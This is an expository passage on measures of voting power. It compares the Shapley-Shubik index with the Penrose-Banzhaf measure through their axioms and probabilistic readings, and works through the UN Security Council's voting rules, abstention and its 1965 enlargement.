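The economist Alvin Roth made this reading precise by applying John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theory to lotteries whose prizes are positions in a game. In that theory, a lottery is worth the average of its prizes' values, weighted by their probabilities. For voting rules, a dictator's seat is worth 1 and a dummy's seat 0. A seat is then worth 0.45 to someone who is indifferent between it and a lottery with a 45% chance of becoming dictator and a 55% chance of becoming a dummy.

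*The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility* (Roth, 1977) proves that the Shapley value is a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, which represents a person's preferences if and only if they are neutral to both ordinary risk and strategic risk. *Utility functions for simple games* (Roth, 1977) covers voting rules.

Ordinary risk comes from a lottery over games. A person is neutral to it if they value a coin toss between two games as much as a single game in which each coalition's worth is the average of its worths in the two. For voting rules, this means that the person values two lotteries equally if each set of "yes" voters has the same chance of passing a proposal in both.

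For example, there could be two lotteries over voting rules. In the first, a coin toss decides whether proposals need the consent of A and B or of A and C. In the second, a coin toss decides between [3; 2, 1, 1] and unanimity among all three. In both lotteries, A and B can pass a proposal without C with probability 1/2, and A and C can pass one without B with the same probability. All three together can always pass one, and B and C alone never can. Someone in A's seat who is neutral to ordinary risk therefore values the two lotteries equally.

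Strategic risk is the uncertainty that comes from dealing with other players. For example, if r people can divide €1 only by unanimous agreement, none of them knows how the bargaining will end, even though no lottery is involved. Someone who values playing this game at exactly €1/r is neutral to strategic risk, and someone who values it at less is averse to it. For voting rules, neutrality means that a seat in an r-member committee that decides unanimously is worth the same as a 1/r chance of being dictator. Roth (1978), in *The Nash Solution and the Utility of Bargaining*, calls this attitude a person's "strategic risk posture" and treats the Shapley value as the risk-neutral case.

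*Power indices and the veil of ignorance* (2002) extends the approach to people who do not know which role they will have. It derives both the Shapley-Shubik index and the Penrose-Banzhaf measure as utilities for lotteries over roles, each assuming a different attitude to risk. This difference in attitude matters to someone who will draw one of three seats by lot.

| Rule for three members | Average Shapley-Shubik index | Average Penrose-Banzhaf measure |
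|---|---|---|
| One member decides alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| [3; 2, 1, 1] | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| Majority | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Unanimity | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Because the index values always add up to one, a person with Shapley-Shubik preferences is indifferent among all four rules, including dictatorship by a member drawn at random. Such a person can use the index to decide which seat to hope for, but not to choose the rule.

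### From Shapley's axioms to the transfer axiom

Felsenthal and Machover show that Shapley and Shubik were wrong to claim in 1954 that any scheme for assigning power "either yields the power index defined above or leads to logical inconsistency". Shapley and Shubik relied on Shapley's 1953 uniqueness proof, which covers all cooperative games and uses the additivity axiom. The sum of two voting rules is never a voting rule, so additivity places no restriction on an index defined only for voting rules.

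Without it, more than one index satisfies Shapley's other axioms. The normalised Penrose-Banzhaf values also add up to one, are equal for voters in equal positions and are zero for dummies, but under [3; 2, 1, 1] they give A 3/5, while the Shapley-Shubik index gives A 2/3.

Pradeep Dubey, a game theorist, filled the gap in 1975 with the transfer axiom. Take any two voting rules v and w. Let "v or w" be the rule that passes a proposal whenever at least one of them would, and "v and w" the rule that passes it only when both would. The axiom requires that, for every voter,

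value under (v or w) + value under (v and w) = value under v + value under w

The four games related by the transfer axiom are all voting rules, so the axiom requires no other kind of game. Kurz, Moyouwou and Touyem (2019), in *An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions*, state Dubey's result that the index is the only one that satisfies transfer, efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom. They also find that these axioms no longer determine a unique index when members choose a number on a scale, such as a tax rate, and they add another axiom for that case.

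The rule [3; 2, 1, 1] shows how transfer works. A proposal passes if A and B both agree or if A and C both agree, and it meets both conditions only if all three agree. By symmetry and efficiency, each of two members who must agree has a value of 1/2, and each of three has 1/3. Hence

A's value = 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3

B's value = 1/2 + 0 − 1/3 = 1/6

The zero is there because B is a dummy when only A and C must agree. C's value is the same as B's.

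Haimanko finds the axiom clearer when it is restated to say that the effect of adding winning sets on each player's power depends only on which sets are added. Adding the set AC turns the rule "A and B must agree" into [3; 2, 1, 1], and it turns unanimity into "A and C must agree". A's Shapley-Shubik index rises by 1/6 in both cases, and B's falls by 1/3. The normalised Penrose-Banzhaf value violates the axiom, because A's value rises by 1/10 in the first case and 1/6 in the second.

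Felsenthal and Machover consider Dubey's axiom "by no means compelling" for a measure of voting power, but any probability of being decisive satisfies it, as long as the voters behave the same way under every rule. For each set of "yes" voters, the number of rules that pass the proposal is the same on both sides of the equation, so the number of rules under which a given voter is decisive is the same too. For bargaining, the axiom is open to the same objection as additivity, since under it A gains nothing from being able to play B and C off against each other.

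### The value of a seat under unanimity

The calculation for A used only the value of a seat when a given number of members must all agree. Suppose a seat among r such members is worth 1/2^(r−1), the probability that the other r − 1 all vote "yes" if each tosses a fair coin. A seat is still worth 1/2 when two members must agree, but only 1/4 when three must. The same steps give 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4 for A and 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 for B, which are their Penrose-Banzhaf values.

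This works for every voting rule. A formula in Haimanko's paper starts from the minimal winning sets, those that lose if any member leaves. It treats each set as a committee that must be unanimous and adds up the voter's values in these committees. It then subtracts the voter's values in the unanimous committees formed by combining every two sets, adds those for every three, and so on. A voter's value is zero in any committee without that voter.

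For [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], the minimal winning sets are AB, ACD, ACE, ADE and BCDE. Most of the terms cancel, and the table shows how often each size of committee remains in the sum.

| Voter | Two members | Three | Four | Five | Value with 1/r | Value with 1/2^(r−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −5 | 1 | 0.450 | 0.688 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.313 |
| C, D, E (each) | 0 | 2 | −3 | 1 | 0.117 | 0.188 |

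A's index, for instance, is 1/2 + 3 × 1/3 − 5 × 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.45. Given the transfer axiom, the two measures differ only in the value they assign to a seat in a unanimous committee of three or more.

On the probability reading, the same disagreement is about the average of p^(r−1), which is 1/r for uniform p and 1/2^(r−1) for p fixed at 1/2. With density 2p the average is 2/(r + 1), and the table's coefficients again give A 0.50. So a utility for seats that is neutral to strategic risk gives the same numbers as a belief that every level of popularity p is equally likely.

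With larger committees, the two valuations lead to very different choices. Suppose someone can have either a seat on a ten-member committee that decides unanimously or a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of deciding everything alone. The seat is worth 1/10 by the Shapley-Shubik index, so a person with those preferences takes it. By the Penrose-Banzhaf measure the seat is worth only 1/512, so the lottery is better.

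Roth's theorem does not show which choice is reasonable. A person who mainly wants to prevent change would value any veto almost as highly as dictatorship, while a reformer would value a seat among ten veto holders at close to nothing. Someone who does not know what the future holder of the seat will want has to choose a value between these two, and no theorem about consistent preferences requires it to be 1/10. An adviser who tells a client that a seat is worth 0.45 is therefore making an assumption about the client's attitude to depending on other people.

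### Deriving the index without assuming that it adds up to one

Efficiency, the axiom that fixes the total at one, is natural for shares of a prize but questionable for influence, and several later axiom systems replace it with other axioms. In the committee of three, let x be the value of a seat under unanimity. By the formula above, a seat under majority rule is worth 1/2 + 1/2 − 2x = 1 − 2x, because A belongs to two of the three winning pairs and the unanimity terms add up to −2x. The index has x = 1/3, so a seat is worth the same under both rules. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure has x = 1/4, which makes a seat worth 1/2 under majority rule, and a replacement for efficiency has to rule out this value of x.

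In 2001 Laruelle and Valenciano proposed a condition requiring that, when a minimal winning set becomes losing, the total loss of its members equal the total gain of everyone else. If AC stops winning under [3; 2, 1, 1], A and C each lose 1/6 on the Shapley-Shubik index and B gains 1/3. On the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, A and C lose 1/4 each but B gains only 1/4. The condition comes close to assuming that the players' values add up to one, without stating it. If gains and losses always balance, removing winning sets never changes the total. Any rule can be reduced to unanimity in this way, including the rule of a dictator, whose total is one, so every rule must have that total.

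In 2011, Einy and Haimanko replaced the exact balance with a weaker condition. If a change of rule increases one voter's power, it must decrease somebody else's, though not necessarily by the same amount. This condition excludes the coin-toss account, under which moving the committee of three from unanimity to majority rule doubles everyone's chance of being decisive. Someone who thinks of power as influence has no reason to rule out a gain for everyone.

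Chen and colleagues (2024) use only three axioms. They assume transfer and the usual treatment of dummies and dictators, and they require a group of voters to have the same power under every rule that treats them equally. In the committee of three, this means x = 1 − 2x, so x = 1/3. But this third axiom assumes the very result that critics of the index find strange, that majority rule and unanimity give a member the same power.

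Haimanko's 2025 axiom system is the most serious attempt to support an influence reading. Its new axiom covers the cases in which one voter becomes inactive and proposals must meet the old quota without that voter's support. It requires a voter's power in the full committee to equal the average of that voter's power over all these cases, counting it as zero when the voter is the inactive one.

In a three-member committee under majority rule, A's value is 0 when A is inactive. When B or C is inactive, A and the remaining member must agree to pass a proposal, so A's value is 1/2. The average over the three cases is (0 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 1/3, which is A's Shapley-Shubik index in the full committee. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure gives A the same values in the three reduced committees but 1/2 in the full committee, which differs from the average.

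The property also holds for A in the five-voter rule:

| Inactive voter | A's index in the reduced committee |
|---|---|
| A | 0 |
| B | 1/2 |
| C, D or E | 7/12 in each case |
| Average over all five cases | 0.45 |

Haimanko proves that the index has this property under every rule without a veto holder. If a veto holder were inactive, nothing could ever pass. But for every group of two or more voters and each voter in it, the axiom only requires the average to be correct under at least one suitable rule without a veto holder. Together with transfer and the dummy axiom, this determines the index without assuming efficiency or symmetry.

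This answers the charge that a total of one must be an artificial normalisation, since the total is now derived. It is less clear whether the averaging property suits influence. Haimanko compares it to robustness against one random absence. But the average includes A's own absence, which lowers it, and it seems odd to require that A have no more influence than this average when everyone is certain to be present. Averaging only over the absences of others gives 1/2 for majority rule among three, which is the Penrose-Banzhaf value. (This match does not hold in general: in the five-voter rule the corresponding average for A is 0.59, while the Penrose-Banzhaf measure is 0.69.) Haimanko's theorem makes an influence reading possible without assuming a fixed total, but someone who doubts that x is 1/3 can reasonably doubt the averaging axiom too.

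### Members with a veto

Another way to test a measure is to check whether it gives sensible results in cases where intuitions are strong. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) does this for veto holders. It proposes five conditions, each with a counterpart for voters who can pass a proposal alone.

| Condition | Shapley-Shubik index | Penrose-Banzhaf measure |
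|---|---|---|
| A bloc made up only of veto holders has no more power than its members had in total before they merged | Meets | Fails |
| The same holds for any bloc with at least one veto holder | Fails | Fails |
| If s veto holders can pass a proposal together, each has at least 1/s of a dictator's power | Meets | Fails |
| A veto holder who belongs to any winning set of s members has at least 1/s of a dictator's power | Meets | Fails |
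| Adding a new veto holder does not change the ratio between the old members' power | Fails | Meets |

The index fails the second condition under [3; 2, 1, 1]. If A and B merge, they can decide every vote, so their bloc has an index of 1, but their separate values add up to only 5/6. Abizadeh and Vetta find this implausible because the members of a bloc give up their freedom to vote differently, and a second "no" adds nothing to A's veto. The payoff reading explains the gain of 1/6 as the amount C could expect to receive before the merger, which C loses because its vote is no longer needed.

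The Penrose-Banzhaf measure fails the first, third and fourth conditions under unanimity. With three members, each has 1/4, which is less than a third of a dictator's power, and a merger raises their total from 3/4 to 1. Abizadeh and Vetta argue that members who can dictate together should each have at least an equal share of a dictator's power. In a unanimous committee of r members, each seat must then be worth at least 1/r. Someone who accepts 1/4 for three members will therefore reject these conditions, so they do not settle the dispute about unanimity.

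The last condition can be tested by adding a fourth member D with a veto to [3; 2, 1, 1], for example by changing the rule to [8; 2, 1, 1, 5]. A's index falls from 2/3 to 5/12 and B's from 1/6 to 1/12, so A goes from having four times B's power to having five times as much. On the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, the veto halves both values and the ratio stays at three to one. Felsenthal and Machover regard the changed ratio as strong evidence against the index as a measure of influence, because they see no mechanism by which D's veto could hurt B more than A.

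A common standard supplies such a mechanism. A and B can now be decisive only if D says "yes", which happens more often on popular proposals. When D agrees, A is decisive with probability 2p − p^2 and B with probability p(1 − p). As p increases, B is decisive less often relative to A, because C is more likely to provide the vote that A needs. Multiplying these probabilities by p, the chance that D says "yes", and averaging over p gives 5/12 for A and 1/12 for B. The changed ratio is therefore correct for voters who share a standard with uniform p. It is an objection only to using the index without that assumption.

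Abizadeh and Vetta also discuss an older condition, which requires a veto holder's *share* of everyone's power to be at least 1/s when a winning set has s members. The index meets this condition, but the normalised Penrose-Banzhaf values do not. Abizadeh and Vetta explain the condition by imagining an outsider who buys the votes of the smallest winning set to pass a proposal. Every winning set includes the veto holder, so the veto holder's vote is worth at least an equal part of the total bribe. In their view, this supports reading the index as an expected payoff, not as influence. But the support is weak, because other divisions of a prize also meet the condition. The nucleolus, for example, divides everything equally among the veto holders if there are any, and every winning set includes all of them, so each receives at least 1/s.

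Only Abizadeh and Vetta's own Recursive Measure meets all five conditions. It gives voters partial credit for outcomes they supported without being decisive, and it weights all divisions equally. Since one measure meets all five, the conditions are consistent with each other. The conditions do not favour the index over the Penrose-Banzhaf measure in general, because each fails a condition that the other meets.

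### Are voters with a common standard clones?

The axioms do not settle whether Straffin's homogeneity assumption can justify an a priori value. Felsenthal and Machover argue that it cannot, because voters under that assumption act like "identical clones".

The word "clones" suggests more agreement than the assumption implies. If three voters were clones who always voted alike, and "yes" and "no" were equally likely, A would be decisive under [3; 2, 1, 1] whenever all three voted "yes", which has probability 1/2, and B and C would never be decisive. The index is instead 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C because voters who share a p still decide separately, and the correlation between two of their votes is only 1/3.

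A more careful version of the objection survives, which is that a correlation of 1/3 and a uniform distribution of p are still claims about the voters. Felsenthal and Machover can add, as Steffen does following the economist Dennis Leech, that independence is the less demanding assumption because it specifies only the average of each voter's p. But a correlation of zero is also a claim about the voters, and a strong one, as the results of large elections show. Steffen regards homogeneity and independence as two extreme cases.

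### Two rules of ignorance

Felsenthal and Machover's case for independence rests on the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when nothing favours one over another. They apply it to the 2^n possible divisions of n voters. One can just as well apply it to the number of "yes" votes, and then split the probability of each number equally among the divisions that produce it. With three voters, the two versions give the following probabilities.

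| "Yes" votes | Possible divisions | Total probability if all divisions are equally likely | Total probability if all counts are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Giving all divisions equal chances yields the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, and giving all counts equal chances yields the Shapley-Shubik index. Both treat all voters alike and treat "yes" and "no" alike. The principle does not determine which to use, because it does not specify which list of possibilities to start from.

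The two assumptions differ in what an observer can learn from votes already cast. Suppose that nine members of an unfamiliar ten-member committee have voted "yes" and the tenth vote is unknown. If all divisions are equally likely, the chance that the tenth member also votes "yes" is still 1/2. If all counts are equally likely, it is 10/11. Most people who knew nothing about a committee would take nine "yes" votes as evidence that the proposal is popular. An observer who stays at 1/2 is certain that the members' votes are unrelated, and it is hard to call that certainty ignorance.

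This is a good argument against treating equally likely divisions as the only neutral starting point, but it does not show that every number of "yes" votes is equally likely. Any distribution that allows p to vary lets the observer learn from the first nine votes, and the uniform distribution is only the simplest. It also has the odd consequence that, in an assembly of 101 members, a unanimous "yes" would be exactly as likely as a vote of 51 to 50.

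The choice does not affect which of two seats is better under a weighted rule, but it can greatly change the figure, as with the 1% and 8% for a member of a 101-seat assembly. Someone who knows only the rule should report both figures, because they know too little to justify the precision of either.

### What counts as a priori information

Often an analyst knows a little more than the rule. Felsenthal and Machover would leave such knowledge out when designing a constitution, because members' preferences and alliances change. Steffen replies that some information is general enough to count as a priori, and distinguishes three levels:

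1. The analyst knows only the quota and the weights. The choice between independence and homogeneity is then arbitrary.
2. The analyst also has general information about the body. Members may be bound by a common norm, for which Steffen's example is Kant's categorical imperative, or they may belong to departments or parties with long-established aims.
3. The analyst knows something about individual voters, such as who tends to join whom on particular issues. Steffen advises caution here, because a member can succeed often just by wanting what most others want.

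Steffen calls a measure a posteriori only if it uses observed voting behaviour. For example, a 1985 study by Stenlund and colleagues weighted each possible coalition in the Swedish parliament by how often it had formed between 1971 and 1979.

On this classification, the index can be an a priori value at the second level if the members have a common norm. Even then, the norm justifies assuming only that the members share the same p. The uniform distribution of p is a separate assumption about the proposals.

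The second level is less secure when it rests on history. Steffen includes the German party system at this level, in which the Social Democrats and Christian Democrats have generally held opposite positions since 1949, with the Free Democrats between them. This summarises past behaviour, even though it involves no vote counts. When Steffen and two co-authors studied the new National Assembly for Wales, they treated the historical positions of Labour and the Liberal Democrats as a priori information. The parties had changed their positions by the time the paper was finished, so the assumption proved inappropriate. A standard written into a body's legal mandate is a safer basis for valuing a seat, since it stays in force when the members or their alliances change.

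## A worked case: the UN Security Council before and after its enlargement

The UN Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Except on procedural matters, a resolution passes if at least nine members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it.

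A permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution. Most published calculations ignore this and allow only "yes" or "no" votes. In these calculations, a resolution needs "yes" votes from all five permanent members and at least four elected ones. The same sets of members win under a weighted rule that gives each permanent member seven votes and each elected member one, with a quota of 39.

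### The two measures

An elected member turns a losing set into a winning one only if the set contains all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected ones. There are 84 such sets, each with eight members, so

index of an elected member = 84 × 8! × 6!/15! = 4/2145 ≈ 0.00186

The ten elected members together have 0.0186, and the five permanent members share the rest equally. Each permanent member has 421/2145, or about 0.1963, which is 105 times the value for an elected member. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) gives the same figures for a Council in which any coalition can form.

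The Penrose-Banzhaf measure gives equal weight to each of the 2^14 = 16,384 possible sets of other members. An elected member is decisive in the same 84 sets, so its value is 84/16384, or 0.0051. A permanent member is decisive if the other four permanent members and at least four elected members vote "yes", which happens in 848 sets. Its value is therefore 848/16384, or 0.052, only about ten times that of an elected member.

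The decisiveness functions show where the difference comes from:

f_elected(p) = 84p^8(1 − p)^6

f_permanent(p) = p^4 × (probability that at least four of the ten elected members say "yes")

| p | Permanent member | Elected member | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0028 | 0.00065 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.052 | 0.0051 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 0.238 | 0.0035 | 67 |
| 0.9 | 0.656 | 0.00004 | 18,000 |
| Average over all p | 0.196 | 0.0019 | 105 |

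An elected member's chance of being decisive peaks at p = 4/7, or about 0.57, and then falls, because popular proposals tend to have enough votes without that member's. A permanent member's chance keeps rising towards 1, because the proposal becomes more likely to pass unless that member vetoes it.

Under the homogeneity assumption, all fourteen other members vote "yes" as often as exactly seven do. At least twelve of the fourteen vote "yes" in 20% of cases, and these cases account for three quarters of a permanent member's index. If each member voted by tossing a coin, such cases would make up only 0.6% of the total. The ratio of 105 therefore depends heavily on how often the Council is almost unanimous.

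### Grouping the members

Partial homogeneity gives each group of members its own p. Suppose first that the permanent members judge independently and the elected ones share a standard. A permanent member is decisive if the other four vote yes (probability 1/16) and at least four elected members do (7/11), so its probability of being decisive is 7/176. An elected member is decisive if all five permanent members vote yes (1/32) and exactly three of the other nine elected members do (1/10), which gives 1/320.

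If the permanent members also share a standard, separate from that of the elected members, a permanent member's four permanent colleagues all vote "yes" with probability 1/5, and all five permanent members do so with probability 1/6. A permanent member is then decisive with probability 7/55, and an elected member with probability 1/60.

| Members who share a standard | Permanent member | Elected member |
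|---|---|---|
| All fifteen | 0.196 | 0.0019 |
| None | 0.052 | 0.0051 |
| Only the elected members | 0.040 | 0.0031 |
| Each class separately | 0.127 | 0.0167 |
| US, UK and France; Russia and China; the elected members | 0.071 (US, UK, France), 0.080 (Russia, China) | 0.0083 |

An elected member is decisive nine times as often when each class has its own standard as when all members share one. Elected members can be decisive when the permanent five agree and the elected ten are divided. This combination is rare under a common standard, because a proposal that all five permanent members support probably has wide support among the elected members too.

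### What the voting record supports

According to Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the Council adopted 44 resolutions in 2025, 61.4% of them with the support of all fifteen members. From 2014 to 2023, the proportion was 83.9%. If all members shared a common standard, with p uniform, about 38% of adopted resolutions would be unanimous. If the elected members had their own standard, one in seven would be, however the permanent members were grouped. If each member voted by coin toss, one in 848 would be. These predictions leave out abstention, but removing the resolutions on which a permanent member abstained would raise the observed proportion.

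The common standard comes closest, but it still predicts too little agreement. One reason may be that sponsors negotiate before a vote and put forward only drafts with a good chance of passing. Vetoes stopped two draft resolutions and two amendments in 2025, and the United Nations reports that fewer drafts failed that year than in 2024. If members shared a standard and only proposals with p above 0.9 reached a vote, 65% of adopted resolutions would be unanimous. In those votes, a permanent member would be decisive with probability 0.82 and an elected member with probability 0.000006. Neither figure is close to the index, so the index is not the probability of being decisive in the votes the Council actually holds.

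Who dissented is evidence against a common standard. In 2025 the United States twice vetoed drafts on Gaza that all fourteen other members supported. China and Russia abstained on the Gaza resolution that passed, and they and Pakistan abstained on one about Haiti. France and the United Kingdom abstained on a Ukraine resolution along with three elected members, Denmark, Greece and Slovenia. The last two groups included both permanent and elected members, so the record does not support a separate standard for each class either. However, the elected members jointly drafted both vetoed Gaza resolutions, which suggests that they share a standard on some subjects.

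*The Security Council*, a study of the Council's voting rules and proposed reforms, finds that the permanent members formed two blocs in General Assembly votes from 1946 to 2002. The United States, the United Kingdom and France were in one, and Russia and China were in the other. Votes correlated positively within the blocs and negatively between them. The study added these correlations to a model in which every member has a one-half chance of voting "yes". This hardly changed the chance of passing a resolution, because the positive and negative correlations largely cancelled out. But in the model, the elected members still voted independently and every member's chance of a "yes" stayed at one half, so it could not represent proposals that are popular with the whole Council.

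Raw counts of agreement are less informative. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025) counts 1,153 UN votes in which France and the United Kingdom both voted "yes", 1,147 for the United Kingdom and the United States, and 1,142 for France and the United States. If most resolutions are unanimous, any two permanent members will have a high total, and only votes on divisive proposals can reveal blocs.

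The record therefore suggests that members' votes have a strong common element, but that blocs sometimes oppose each other. Partial homogeneity cannot represent this opposition, so no row of the table reliably estimates how often a member is decisive.

### What prize could the members divide?

If the Council had a fixed sum to divide, the core would leave the elected members with nothing. The other fourteen members can win without any given elected member, so they could take that member's share for themselves. The permanent members could divide the whole sum among themselves in any proportions. The index gives each elected member about $186,000 out of $100 million, or $1.86 million for all ten.

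It is hard to say what this prize could be. Shapley used the Council as one of his examples when he called the acquisition of power the payoff, but Felsenthal and Machover point out that the Council's decisions, such as a call for a ceasefire, are public goods or public harms.

Some private benefits come with a seat. *The Security Council* cites research by Kuziemko and Werker, who found that US aid to a country rises by 59% on average when the country joins the Council, and UN aid by 8%. Other research links elected membership to more World Bank projects and to IMF loans with fewer conditions. If this money buys votes, the votes have a price even though the core assigns them a value of zero. But the members do not divide a fixed sum, and the United States pays instead of receiving a share, so the increases cannot confirm the index's 0.186%.

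The chairs of the Council's sanctions committees and other subsidiary bodies are more like a prize, because their number is limited. Algeria, an elected member, held two of them in 2025. But members fill these posts by agreement, so the voting rule for resolutions is a poor guide to who gets them. In 2025 they did not reach agreement until 29 May.

### When permanent members abstain

The UN Charter requires nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this would let a permanent member block a resolution by abstaining. Felsenthal and Machover (2014), in *Voting power in the UN Security Council*, trace how practice moved away from this reading. Since 1946 the Council has not treated a permanent member's abstention as a veto, and it extended this practice to permanent members that do not take part in a vote (1947) or are absent (1950).

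The Ukraine resolution of February 2025 passed with ten votes although France and the United Kingdom abstained. In a yes-or-no model that counts abstention as "no", their abstentions would be vetoes and the resolution would fail. Counting abstention as "yes" doesn't work either, because a resolution could then pass with four elected members in favour and all five permanent members abstaining. For an elected member, abstaining always has the same effect as voting "no".

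In *Models and reality*, Felsenthal and Machover (2002) report that virtually all the literature on a priori voting power left out abstention as a separate option, and that writers even misstated the Council's rule to fit this omission. Felsenthal and Machover suggest that researchers' theory influenced how they read the rule.

In their 2014 calculation, permanent members vote "yes", abstain or vote "no" with probability 1/3 each, while elected members vote "yes" or "no" with probability 1/2 each. A permanent member counts as decisive if moving one step, from "yes" to abstention or from abstention to "no", would defeat the resolution.

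| | Yes or no only | With abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution passes | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Permanent member decisive | 0.052 | 0.078 |
| Elected member decisive | 0.0051 | 0.024 |
| Ratio | 10 | 3.2 |

An elected member is decisive if no permanent member says "no" and exactly eight of the other fourteen members say "yes". The first condition has probability (2/3)^5. If it holds, a permanent member is as likely to say "yes" as to abstain, so each of the fourteen says "yes" with probability 1/2, and the second condition has probability 0.183. An elected member is therefore decisive with probability 0.024. Elected members gain because their votes can replace those of permanent members who abstain.

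Felsenthal and Machover also give normalised values of 0.104 for a permanent member and 0.048 for an elected member, a ratio of only 2.2. These values come from dividing raw counts, but a permanent member's count is out of 82,944 possibilities and an elected member's is out of 124,416. Normalising the counts ignores this difference and distorts the comparison. The ratio of the probabilities is 3.2.

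Freixas and Lucchetti (2014), in *Power in voting rules with abstention*, assume that each of the fifteen members is equally likely to vote "yes", abstain or vote "no", and find that a permanent member has about twice the power of an elected one. They also split each member's power into two parts. A permanent member's choice between "yes" and abstention matters with probability 0.0146, and its choice between abstention and "no" with probability 0.0080. For an elected member the figures are 0.0111 and zero. Permanent members are decisive more often even in the choice between "yes" and abstention, largely because an elected member's vote matters only if none of the five permanent members casts a veto, while a permanent member's vote depends on only the other four.

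In *Ternary Voting Games*, Machover and Felsenthal (1997) extended the Shapley-Shubik index to rules that allow abstention. But this third option removes the main advantage of the roll-call model. *Generalized roll-call model for the Shapley-Shubik index* points out that a voter's chance of being pivotal then depends on how likely each option is, even if all voters behave alike.

For example, suppose a council has two members, one of whom has a veto, and a proposal needs at least one "yes" and no veto to pass. The other member is pivotal only if the veto holder speaks first and abstains. If the veto holder abstains with probability b and the order is random, the other member is pivotal with probability b/2, which can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

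If Security Council members vote in random order with the probabilities from the 2014 calculation, each elected member is pivotal with probability 0.012 and each permanent member with probability 0.176, a ratio of 15. If permanent members never abstained and everyone tossed a fair coin, these probabilities would be 0.0019 and 0.196, the values of the usual index, and the ratio would be 105. The Council's actual rule lets permanent members abstain, which makes an elected member pivotal more than six times as often.

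### The enlargement of 1965

Until 31 August 1965, the Council had six elected members, and a resolution needed seven of eleven votes. This comparison again leaves out abstention, so a resolution needed the votes of all five permanent members and at least two elected ones. An elected member was therefore decisive if all the permanent members and exactly one of the other five elected members voted "yes". Its index was 5 × 6! × 4!/11! = 1/462.

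| | Seven of eleven | Nine of fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| Index of a permanent member | 19.74% | 19.63% |
| Index of an elected member | 0.216% | 0.186% |
| Index of all elected members together | 1.30% | 1.86% |
| Penrose-Banzhaf measure, permanent member | 5.57% | 5.18% |
| Penrose-Banzhaf measure, elected member | 0.488% | 0.513% |

Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good* uses the index to show that each elected member lost power, although elected members as a group gained it. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) concludes from the normalised Penrose-Banzhaf values that the new rule gives elected members more power. Normalised values were misleading in Ireland's case, but here each elected member's unnormalised value also rises, by 5%.

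The two measures disagree because whether a single elected member gained influence from the enlargement depends on the popularity, p, of the proposals that come up. An elected member's decisiveness function was 5p^6(1 − p)^4 before the change and is 84p^8(1 − p)^6 now. The new function is higher only for p between about 0.42 and 0.58. The fair-coin measure sets p at 0.5, in the middle of this range, while the Shapley-Shubik index averages over all values of p.

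The rise in the joint index does not show that the elected members gained influence as a group. Under the homogeneity assumption, the index is the average number of elected members who are decisive in a vote. That average rose because more of them are now decisive at the same time, even though the chance that at least one is decisive fell from 1 in 205 to 1 in 264. For example, if all the permanent members and exactly three elected members vote "yes", any of the other seven could pass the resolution by switching.

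The joint index is more useful to a country that does not yet have a seat. If all eligible countries are equally likely to win one and their number stays the same, the value of a country's prospects is proportional to the joint index, provided that the country has the neutral attitudes to risk assumed in Roth's theorem. The enlargement raises this value by 44%, because the country's greater chance of election outweighs the 14% fall in the value of each elected seat.

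Comparing index values across rules thus requires something to stay the same, which depends on the reading. For probabilities, p must be uniform and the members must share a standard under both rules. This would fail if the four new members brought different views, or if sponsors changed their proposals to suit the new rule. For payoffs, the prize must be the same, since a smaller share of a larger prize can be worth more. For a priori values, the same person's attitudes to risk must apply to both seats.

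### Equal values under unanimity and majority

Felsenthal and Machover consider it a flaw that the index gives each of n members 1/n under both unanimity and majority rule, as in the committee of three. In the Council, procedural decisions need any nine votes and allow no veto, while presidential statements, which are formal statements by the Council, need the support of all fifteen members. Each member's index is 1/15 under both rules, but the Penrose-Banzhaf measure is 0.18 for procedural decisions and 0.00006 for presidential statements.

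On the probability reading, a member is decisive equally often under both rules, because exactly eight of the other fourteen members say "yes" as often as all fourteen do. But a procedural proposal has a 7/16 chance of passing, compared with 1/16 for a statement.

The equality also disappears once a member knows its own view.

| Decision | Decisive, given one's own "yes" | Decisive, given one's own "no" | Average |
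|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural matter | 9/120 | 7/120 | 1/15 |
| Presidential statement | 15/120 | 1/120 | 1/15 |

A member who supports a proposal is decisive more often under unanimity than under the nine-vote rule. The reverse is true of opponents, because under unanimity a member who opposes a statement is decisive only if no one else opposes it, and opponents are rarely alone.
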